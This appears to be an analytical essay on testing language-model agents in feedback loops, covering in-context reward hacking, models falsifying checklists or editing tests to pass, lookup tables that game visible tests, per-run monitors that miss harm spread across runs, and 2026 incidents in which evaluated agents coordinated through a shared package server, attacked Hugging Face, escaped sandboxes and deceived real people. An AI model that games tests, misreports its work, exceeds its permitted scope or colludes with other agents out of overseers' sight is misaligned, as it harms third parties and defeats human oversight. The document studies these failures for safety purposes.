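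Rounding doesn't help with text. If two aircraft are 30,000 feet apart, moving one by 10 feet hardly changes what the system should do, so a tool can treat nearby states together. But adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, and nobody has a grid for text in which all the inputs in a cell call for the same action.

Images raise a similar problem, which researchers have avoided only by simplifying a great deal. In the taxiing study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, the camera images were 200 by 360 pixels in colour. To make verification possible, earlier researchers had reduced them to 8 by 16 pixels in grey and used a second network to generate them from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the scene. The proof covers only the images this second network can generate. There is no established way to describe mathematically all the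 images a real camera might take, and the shop would have the same difficulty with everything its customers might write.

The plant is also harder to analyze. Two aircraft on steady courses follow a few lines of equations, which can also be run backwards. In the shop, f includes a database, an operating system and several people. Engineers could describe some of the software exactly, as Doshi and colleagues did for their calendar agent. But deleting a file can't be run backwards in the same way, because the file could have contained anything, which leaves an enormous number of possible earlier states.

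Randomness also changes what a proof could show. A language model usually gives almost every possible output some probability, however small, so the reachable set strictly contains nearly every state that the agent's permissions allow. A proof could still cover the read-only account, as long as the agent can't get another account. If the agent is allowed to drop tables, then strictly it can lose the orders, whichever model the shop uses. The shop then has to run the agent to find out how likely that is.

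## Whether feedback makes language-model agents fail in ways single-response tests miss

Some failures may appear only after the results of an agent's own actions have entered its input. Giving the model single requests and marking the replies would miss these failures. That method takes far fewer resources than running the agent in a simulated environment, and it would be enough if the replies predicted what happens over a long run.

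### In-context reward hacking

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of failures caused by feedback. In ordinary reward hacking, developers train a model by rewarding it for something measurable that stands in for what they want, and the model learns to raise the measure in ways they didn't intend. *In-context reward hacking* happens at run time, when a model with fixed weights pursues a goal through feedback and causes harmful side effects.

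Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, express the idea as two inequalities:

R_h(τ(t)) > R_h(τ(1)) and R_s(τ(t)) < R_s(τ(1))

τ(t) is the trajectory up to step t, and R_h and R_s are its helpfulness and safety scores. The agent gets better at its task and less safe at the same time.

Pan and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In *output-refinement*, the agent keeps revising what it produces. Their example is an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In *policy-refinement*, the agent changes its approach, typically after an error. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to delete a list of tasks, one of which is protected. When the deletion fails, the agent tries to remove the protection, which a person who saw only the original request would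 have no reason to expect.

According to the slides for Pan and colleagues' *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, both effects grew with more rounds of feedback, and neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. People who write prompts may forget a safety constraint, and models don't always follow the constraints they get.

Wan and colleagues later tested both processes on four models that are now old. In the Twitter task, each model revised tweets over several rounds, with GPT-3.5 judging how engaging they were. The table below gives the share of runs in which toxicity, the side effect, tended to rise. In the other task, the models used simulated tools, and GPT-4 judged whether they did anything unsafe, such as leaking private data or losing money. The "safety prompt" told the model to put safety ahead of its task.

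| Model | Toxicity rose | Toxicity rose, with safety prompt | Unsafe tool use | Unsafe tool use, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 22.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 33.1% | 14.6% |

If toxicity only fluctuated at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is less alarming than it looks. The figures for the other three models are well above half, although the reported statistics imply only about 20 runs for Llama. The measure also counts any upward trend, however small, so it doesn't show how toxic the tweets became.

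GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on Twitter and better with tools, so greater capability had no consistent effect. The safety prompt helped in every case, but by very different amounts. Wan and colleagues reduced GPT-4's Twitter figure to 36.7% by changing the harness. Their harness has the model list a task's risks before starting, then generates several candidate outputs and picks one that is both safe and useful. In their recommended setting, this took about five times as many model calls per tool task.

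### Three recommendations for testing

Pan and colleagues recommend that testers run more feedback cycles, simulate several kinds of feedback loop, and inject atypical observations such as unexpected errors.

The number of cycles matters because models that behave alike at first can diverge. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) measured how often models engaged with posts in a public forum over four turns. On the first turn, Claude engaged 60.3% of the time and gpt-oss-20B 57.8%, a difference within the margin of error. By the fourth turn, Claude was at 58.0% and gpt-oss-20B at 40.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 72.5% to 99.8%. Engaging with a post isn't harmful in itself, so this is evidence about how behaviour changes over turns, not about safety.

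Wan and colleagues tried the other two recommendations. To simulate a different loop, they had several agents compete and showed all of them the most engaging tweet after each round. Toxicity rose in 68.9% of GPT-4's runs, slightly below the 76.0% without competition, so adding competition did not reveal a worse failure.

Simulated errors had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 acted unsafely in 10% of tool runs with no errors, 14% with at most one, and 32% with at most two. With at most three, the share fell to 8%, perhaps because the agent gave up before doing any damage. GPT-4 stayed between 4% and 10% throughout, since it tended to stop when it couldn't finish safely. A tester who compared only runs with no errors and runs with at most three would have concluded that errors make no difference to GPT-3.5.

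### Reflection after a low score

To measure the effect of feedback, researchers need to compare the same model on the same task with and without it. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) did this with four OpenAI models. In its main task, a user has started an expensive experiment and asks the model to confirm that everyone completed a checklist beforehand. The checklist shows that the model's own items are unfinished, and it is too late to do them. A false report earns a higher reward than an honest one.

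In one condition, the model had a single attempt. In the other, the researchers showed it its low reward, asked it to reflect on how it could do better, and let it try again with its weights unchanged and the earlier attempts still in its input.

GPT-4o mini never gamed the task in 10,240 single attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of runs. Extra attempts alone can't explain this. The single-attempt result means the rate per attempt is probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce gaming at most about 0.3% of the time. Among the other models, GPT-4o gamed the task in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%, and with reflection the rates reached 97%. More capable models gamed the task more often and after fewer rounds.

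This is strong evidence that a single-response test can miss a behaviour almost entirely. It is weaker evidence about how often the behaviour would occur in use, because gaming was the only way to get a high reward, and an agent that reported honestly would repeatedly receive feedback that it had failed. However, reflection without further training never produced a success in the most serious task, where the model had to rewrite the code that computes its own reward.

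The shop could set up a similar loop by accident. Suppose its harness sends the agent back to work until the agent reports that a migration finished without warnings. The agent can end the loop by fixing the cause of the warnings or by turning them off.

### Newer coding agents

Feedback made much less difference in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which alters programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. An agent can then pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test or writing a program that recognises it. On the harder set of tasks, models cheated 33% of the time on average with one submission, and 38% when they could submit up to ten times and learn which tests had failed. Most of the cheating therefore didn't depend on repeated submissions. But even the agents with one submission probably weren't giving single responses, because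 by default agents on these tasks had tools and could read the test files before submitting.

Prompts sometimes had a far larger effect. On the easier tasks, the strictest prompt, which told models to stop and explain if a test was flawed, lowered GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the same prompt. On the harder tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even with strict instructions. Letting it end the run and ask for a human lowered that to 9%, but the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Pan and colleagues' finding that prompts don't solve the problem therefore still seems right in general, though a good prompt can do more for some newer models than that finding suggests.

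Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, studied what happens when feedback is wrong. In each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests. Six models then revised their programs over eight rounds. After each round, the models saw one test their program had failed, which could be one of the two with swapped outputs. Correct tests hidden from the models measured whether the programs worked.

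All six models did worse over the rounds. GPT-5 often broke a working program in response to a wrong test and fixed it when it next saw a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved steadily when all the tests were correct. An evaluation that scored only the first program would have missed the decline. For most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong test made sense. A conscientious programmer might do the same if not told that tests can be wrong, so most of these failures don't look like cheating.

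*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by the company Weco AI presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows the clearest growth over time. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each spent 100 steps trying to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. At each step, the agent edited the code, ran a public speed test and chose which versions to develop further. The researchers then measured whether the optimised code made a complete training job run faster.

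Many programs improved on the public test without speeding up the job. The difference between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Across all versions of the experiment, 73.8% of these optimisations improved the public measure but not the real one. For a second set of tasks, such as scheduling and packing, the share was 46.8%.

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, which is too broad because an agent can honestly make one component faster without making the whole job faster. The researchers also had the agent review its own history for signs of hacking whenever its score improved. This lowered the rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-chip tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the others.

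Part of the growth may come from the search procedure, with no change in what the model tends to write. If a harness keeps whichever of many versions scores best on an imperfect test, it will tend to keep versions that exploit the test's flaws. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, documents a case of this. An agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. At one point it wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search procedure selected another of the agent's versions, a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

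The model wrote the table, so a defender of model assurance can fairly blame the model. But the model had also written the real compiler, which the harness discarded. A better selection rule would have delivered a partly working program using the same model. Across all 30 tasks in *SpecBench*, though, the choice of search procedure mattered less than the model's capability. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Deliberate exploits like the table were rare, and agents more often built features that worked separately but failed when combined.

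More steps don't always make an agent behave worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed an agent whose harness was rewritten repeatedly, with each version selected by its score. Reward hacking on 38 separate test cases fell over successive versions, even though the score didn't measure reward hacking. The study couldn't identify which rewrites caused the drop.

These results suggest that feedback does the most damage when it rewards something other than what the user wants. McKee-Reid and colleagues rewarded false reports, Chen and colleagues supplied wrong tests, and the speed test measured one component instead of the whole job. When the feedback was correct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved with every round. A safety claim about an agent therefore needs to list the accuracy of the agent's feedback among its operating conditions.

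### Repetition across runs

A deployed agent also runs many times, and a small chance of failure can add up over runs as it can over the steps of a single run. Suppose each run fails with probability ε, independently of the others. A run succeeds with probability 1 − ε, so N runs all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N, and

P(at least one failure in N runs) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safeguard that works 95% of the time. If the shop's agent has such a safeguard and does one job every night, the formula (with ε = 5% and N = 14) gives a 51% chance that it will fail at least once within two weeks.

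At the other extreme, failures may be fully correlated, so either every run fails or none does. The chance of at least one failure then stays at 5%, however many runs there are. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, as it was for shops that share one model.

Which case applies depends on whether the cause of failure changes from run to run. If the agent fails because it happens to sample a bad output, each run carries an independent risk. If it fails because it mishandles tables with more than a million rows, it fails every night at shops that have such a table and never at the others. Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. For example, if half of all shops have a failure rate of 10% per run and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, and a randomly chosen shop has about a 39% chance of at least one failure in 14 runs.

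Wu and colleagues show that the risk of at least one failure grows over repeated runs even if the runs aren't strictly independent, as long as each run has at least a 5% chance of failure whatever happened in the runs before it. Over 14 runs, that risk is at least 51%. So the shop needs to know how likely the agent is to fail after a series of clean runs. If failure depends on the size of a table that never changes, one clean run is good evidence that the next will be clean too, but if failure is due to chance, clean runs don't make the next one any safer.

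Wu and colleagues' own measurements show why the formula needs checking. They ran an agent with ordinary safeguards through sequences of tasks while someone tried to make it do harm. The attack succeeded in 2.9% of 5-run sequences, 6.2% of 10-run sequences, and 6.2% of 20-run sequences. If runs were independent, the 5-run rate would imply 5.7% at 10 runs, which is close to the measured rate, and 11.1% at 20, which is much too high.

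Feedback can make failures cluster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more errors when its input contains its own earlier errors, and that showing it fewer past turns helps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises that research and adds that larger models are affected too, but that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer. Many agents also repeat an action that has just failed, though in *TIDE* (2026) this was common in small models and negligible in the largest ones. Current frontier agents, which are large and usually reason first, may therefore suffer less from both problems.

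Starting each run with an empty conversation doesn't make the runs independent if they share an environment. The agent may read files that it wrote in an earlier run, or notes that other agents left on shared infrastructure. The environment can also deteriorate: if each run uses up some disk space, the first 13 can succeed and the fourteenth can fail because the disk is full. Testing the first run wouldn't reveal this, however often the tester repeated it.

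### Checks that reset between runs

Many safeguards check each run without using information from earlier runs, so they can miss harm that builds up across runs. Wu and colleagues worked out when such misses are unavoidable.

Suppose the shop keeps 14 backups. Every night, a separate program writes a new one, and the agent deletes the oldest to save space. A check confirms that the agent deleted only the oldest backup and that its instructions allowed this. Then the other program stops writing backups. The agent keeps deleting one a night, the check passes each time, and after 14 nights there are no backups left.

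The check received exactly the same information as it would in a normal fortnight, so it must raise alarms equally often in both cases. If it were strict enough to catch 90% of the fortnights that end without backups, it would also raise a false alarm in 90% of the normal ones. Using a more capable model as the checker wouldn't help. Wu and colleagues prove this for any check whose inputs, over the whole series of runs, have the same probabilities in the harmful and harmless cases.

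The proof depends on that condition, and resetting alone doesn't guarantee it. A check that resets each night can still catch the problem if its input includes the number of remaining backups. A check that keeps its full history will miss the problem if that history contains only the nightly deletions, because 14 deletions look the same whether or not new backups are arriving. The shop has to give the check information that differs between the two cases.

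When a warning sign appears only once, the check needs to keep a record of it. Some systems use a risk score that decreases over time. If the score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% with each run that shows no new warning sign, it falls to 0.56 and then to 0.39. With an alarm level of 0.5, the warning no longer triggers the alarm after two such runs, even if nobody has dealt with the cause.

Wu and colleagues built a set of checks that keep their records across runs. In tests of violations that span several runs, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against these checks, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for the alternatives. But each kind of attack broke a rule that one of the new checks was designed to enforce, so the result shows that the checks work as intended, not that they would catch other harms. Keeping records across runs can also block legitimate work. When warnings never expired and there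 was no procedure for clearing them, the agent didn't complete its full list of legitimate tasks in any run. The shop would need someone with the authority to investigate a warning and reset the score.

### Testing a model on realistic histories

A defender of model assurance can reply that most of these failures are still facts about the model. The weights don't change during a run, so whatever the agent does on round eight is the model's response to that round's input. A tester could save that input, with all the earlier attempts and error messages, and give it to the model as a single test question. On this view, earlier tests missed the failures because their questions were too short. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports the general point, since it found that frontier models game badly specified tasks without any training on those tasks.

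This would work well for some failures. McKee-Reid and colleagues could have saved GPT-4o mini's input after a failed attempt and a reflection, then sampled the next attempt from it thousands of times. This would measure the risk at that point with less compute than repeating the whole run.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues provides some evidence that what a model learns from recorded histories carries over to live use. They took histories recorded from an earlier version of a small model, Qwen3 8B, inserted wrong test results, and trained the model to write the next program correctly. When they then ran it live with wrong feedback, its success rate rose by 2.8 points over eight rounds to 50.5%, whereas without training on the altered histories it fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. The model trained on the altered histories did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct feedback,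 perhaps because it had come to act on feedback too rarely.

The method depends on the recorded histories resembling those the tested model would produce. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for training. The loss from using recorded histories instead of live ones is at most proportional to T√η, where T is the number of rounds and η limits how far the model's output probabilities may move from those of the model that made the recordings. The bound therefore grows with longer runs and less similar models.

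Small differences between models can add up quickly over many steps. Suppose that, given the same history, an old and a new model can be matched so that they produce the same output 99% of the time. The chance that they still share the same history after t steps is then at least 0.99^t. This lower bound is about 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 13% after 200. The practical difference may be much smaller, because two histories can differ in ways that don't matter, but the tester can't assume that it is.

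In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 alternated between broken and working programs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accumulated errors. So a test set recorded from GPT-5 would contain few of the histories in which Claude performs worst. Retraining a model to fix a failure causes the same problem, because the retrained model will act differently and reach situations that aren't in the recordings.

A recording also lacks the output of any command the recorded agent didn't run. Suppose the recorded agent listed the backups and the new one checks the free disk space instead. The recording doesn't include the database server's reply about disk space, so the tester has to get it from a real or simulated server, which makes the test a closed loop.

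Even a perfect recording can't show that an action is harmful if the harm depends on something missing from the recording. On the night the shop's agent deletes the last backup, its input is the same as on any normal night. A tester who looks only at the history has no grounds for marking the deletion as wrong, and no amount of training could teach the model to delete on normal nights but refuse on this one.

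Recorded histories are therefore most useful for repeating a known failure with little effort, for example to check whether a small update has fixed it. To find failures that nobody has recorded, the shop has to let the new agent act and see what situations it gets into.

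## Whether the model or its surroundings caused the agent incidents in 2026 safety tests

Testing a new agent in a closed loop is risky because the agent acts during the test, and its actions can affect things outside it. This happened several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took action against real people and organisations. Anthropic found that its agents had attacked real systems in tests that should have been offline. All three organisations have published detailed accounts, which people cite both to blame the models and to blame the surroundings the testers put them in.

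### How isolated agents came to act together

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computer, but many agents shared a login to the internal package server, from which they installed software. This server was a part of the environment that all these agents could read and change.

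Agents had been leaving notes in the store since May. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent in a training run that needed a protein data file it couldn't reach. It wrote a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. A day later, other agents exploring the store found notes like this and began to add their own. The shared login allowed this, so no hacking was needed. OpenAI took the store offline on July 5, after staff found that agents had taken control of it, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7 with tighter rules. On July 8, agents worked out another way to leave messages.

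Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts. About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack typically began with agents that had received an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score. They targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

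On July 11, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it on the board. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly joined the attack, and hundreds left other projects to do so. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

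Each agent's messages became input for the others, so this was a closed-loop failure in the full sense. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. Testing one agent in one sandbox might have shown that it was willing to cheat, but couldn't have shown how several hundred agents would divide up the work.

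### What the surroundings explain

The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent that has tried everything it knows can't easily tell the difference.

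Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning also took part in the board more often. The testers chose these allowances, and set some far above those in OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI reports that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked. But a longer run also gives an agent more opportunities to come across the board, even if its tendencies don't change.

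The board itself also had an effect. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. Among those active on the board during the attack, nearly all joined. The comparison isn't clean, because agents with impossible tasks and long runs were more likely to find the board. Still, it is hard to believe that 700 agents would each have attacked Hugging Face on their own. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and of these only persistence is a property of the model.

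OpenAI's preliminary experiments with Codex, its coding agent, are also evidence that the surroundings caused the incidents. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop in the production ChatGPT harness to less than 1% of its level with the simpler, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

These effects are very large, but several things limit what we can conclude from them. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and prevent harmful actions, and this instruction may account for much of the drop. The phrase "can drop" also sounds more like a favourable case than an average. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test setup, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

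A 100-fold drop in the risk from a single agent may also reduce the risk from a large group by much less. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and each independently has a 1% chance of starting a message board. At least one almost certainly will. If each agent's chance falls to 0.01%, the probability that at least one will is still about 86%. Once a board exists, agents that would never have started one can join it.

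### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. It reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs, including the models' written reasoning, and found that training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour seen in July.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make it show a particular time. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, took control of the machine it was running on, and changed the time from there. The post then showed the right time, so the agent received its reward. OpenAI says that faults like this are hard to avoid when training involves so many tasks. The main model in the attack was an internal research model. The rate of out-of-bounds probing rose during part of one training run that contributed to it.

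In rare cases, models also learned to communicate through channels that nobody had provided for that. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes the habit of communicating spread to situations without the tool. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat over the training run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply.

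This is good evidence that the model itself contributed to the incident. It is weaker evidence that the rewards caused the increase, because OpenAI doesn't compare the model with one trained without the faulty tasks. Training was also outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for this part of the account.

Training also makes it hard to separate the model from its surroundings, because the model's actions affect what it experiences, and training on that experience changes the model. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could leave notes in the software store and use it to reach the internet. If the model learned from this to look for other agents there, a fault that was in the surroundings in May was also in the model's weights by July, and deleting the board could not remove it. OpenAI hasn't shown that this happened,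 but it would help explain why agents had a new board a day after testing resumed. In that case, people who blame the model and people who blame the surroundings could be describing the same fault at different times.

### Seven models in one test

Unlike the Hugging Face incident, AISI's test allows a comparison between models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two versions of an exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

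In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. These totals are a poor basis for comparing the models. AISI didn't run every model equally often, and most of the actions were connected steps by one agent, which the totals count separately. It is better to compare the share of runs in which anything out of scope happened:

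| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same underlying tendency and the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the two models probably differ. The table gives much weaker evidence about the other five models, which averaged about nine runs each. A model as prone to incidents as Mythos 5 would still have none in nine runs about 12% of the time.

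However, the runs were not independent. Each had a fresh sandbox, but they all shared the internet, which kept traces of earlier runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol, in one of its two actions, reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The 2% figure therefore implies more certainty than the evidence supports.

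The tasks also varied. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt wrongly suggested to the agent that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The comparison between models is fair only if they received these faulty prompts about equally often. AISI doesn't think the prompts explain all the out-of-scope behavior, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

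OpenAI's harness comparison and AISI's comparison of models are the most direct evidence on each side, and each leaves open what the other one tested:

| | OpenAI's comparison | AISI's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What stayed the same | The model and the hacking tasks | The exercise, the open internet access and the disabled filters, apart from faulty prompts and traces of earlier runs |
| What changed | The harness and system prompt, together | The model |
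| Result | The tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold | Out-of-scope actions in 21% of runs with Mythos 5, 3% with Sol and none of 44 with the others |
| What it can show | Surroundings can suppress most of this behaviour without any change to the weights | Models can behave differently in similar surroundings |
| What it can't show | How much of the drop is due to the prompt, or whether other models would respond in the same way | Whether the models would still differ with clear instructions or restricted internet access |

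The factor of 100 and the sevenfold difference between Mythos 5 and Sol both depend on which harnesses and models the testers chose, so comparing them doesn't show that surroundings matter more than the model. Five of AISI's models had no out-of-scope runs, so a different pair of models could have produced a much larger ratio.

### Changing the model and the surroundings separately

Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents comes closer to testing both possible causes. The company identified four incidents, all in hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

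To see what would have stopped the agents, Anthropic took the recordings of these incidents, edited them at chosen points, and let the model continue from there. The table gives the share of continuations in which the model went on acting against the target:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Went on without it | Went on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
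| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, just before the next action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |

A single sentence could change the outcome completely, which supports the view that the surroundings caused the incidents. But which sentence worked depended on the model. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the target was a real company, so more evidence of this made no difference, but a clear statement that it had no permission did. With the notice on the target's system, most of the remaining activity was read-only.

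Mythos 5 mostly obeyed the reminder when it was the latest thing in its input, but the effect weakened after three turns of its own activity. OpenAI's 100-fold drop may therefore not hold up in long runs, since the system prompt comes at the start of the input and a long run puts a lot of text after it. The cases differ, though, because Mythos 5 was already well into an attack when it got the reminder, and it may be easier to keep an agent within bounds from the beginning.

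Letting the model give up also helped. In one incident, an internal research model started looking for new targets after its assigned one had shut down. When Anthropic edited the instructions to let it end an unworkable task without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering the shutdown. In the incident with an early version of Opus 4.6, the agent tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and it went on to break into a third party's systems. It is hard to put all the blame on the model, since it tried to abort, but it could have stopped attacking even without a working way to abort the task.

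Anthropic also put eight of its models through the same simulated exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs. The other seven models ranged from 12% to 39%, with the newer Opus 5 at 31% and Mythos 5.1 at 33%. An automated tester was trying to bring out bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high. In every run with severely harmful behaviour, the model's output also expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. That belief was correct, so the results may not carry over to real systems.

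The ranking of the models changed with the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the less harmful models in the hacking exercise, at 27%, but in ordinary programming tasks that it couldn't finish within its sandbox, it tried to get out 70% of the time. Mythos 5 tried 59% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never did. A single number for each model's "tendency to go out of bounds" would hide these differences.

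The best evidence that training can cause an attack like the one on Hugging Face comes from another of Anthropic's simulations. Anthropic gave agents an impossible task, a software store with notes from other agents, and a simple route to a simulated Hugging Face. None of the eight production models, which included the ordinary Opus 4.8, attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs, so the difference almost certainly comes from the training.

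The experiment held the surroundings fixed, and the attack occurred only after a particular kind of training. This is strong evidence against the idea that an impossible task and a message board would lead any capable model to attack. The experiment doesn't show how much cheating in ordinary training is enough to produce such an attack, and it didn't include OpenAI's models.

### Mitchell, Hobbhahn and Martin on the cause

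Scientific American asked three experts about the incidents in August. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, blames the flawed or permissive surroundings that people gave the agents. Mitchell sees the incidents as a form of reward hacking, an old problem in machine learning: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the choices that made the incidents possible, and is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

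Two other commentators interpreted AISI's incident similarly. Willison (2026), a software developer, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no cyber filters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read AISI's published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't specify how agents could use the internet.

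Mitchell's explanation fits the task, but it doesn't explain why the agents, all of which were asked to hack, stayed in scope in 112 of the 122 runs. The loophole argument also depends on what one expects of a model. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to deceive real people. AISI was relying on a disposition it hadn't tested, so both the test, which lacked the instruction, and the model, which lacked the disposition, were at fault.

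Marius Hobbhahn attributes the incidents more to the model than to its surroundings, because the same behaviour has appeared at several developers, but he says the science is too immature to tell whether the behaviour is inevitable. Anthropic's newer models are some evidence that it isn't inevitable, since Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in every simulation where Mythos 5 had done badly. But they also support his remark that "currently we don't know how to get rid of it", because a third of Mythos 5.1's runs in the hacking exercise still included severe harm.

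The recurrence across developers is hard to interpret because the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all hacking exercises with safeguards turned off. The agents therefore shared unusual surroundings as well as a tendency to go out of bounds. Separating the effects of the two would require knowing how often the same models go out of bounds in everyday work.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the incidents as one problem. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. But he says the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents: "You just don't test without monitoring."

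OpenAI's report provides good support for this. The company has since begun monitoring written reasoning, and estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI noticed its incident when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, after the worst actions had begun. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

OpenAI did have some monitoring. On June 27, almost two weeks before the new board appeared, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the software store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' communication meant. In Leveson's terms, the feedback reached controllers who could have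 acted on it, but they didn't recognise the hazard because their process model was wrong. More monitoring would have helped only if it also changed how people interpreted the alerts.

Mitchell, Hobbhahn and Martin disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly explaining different things. Hobbhahn explains why an agent takes an unauthorised route when it finds one, Mitchell explains why such routes existed, and Martin explains why nobody stopped the agents in time. An incident needs all three causes, so people who agree about the facts can still emphasise different ones.

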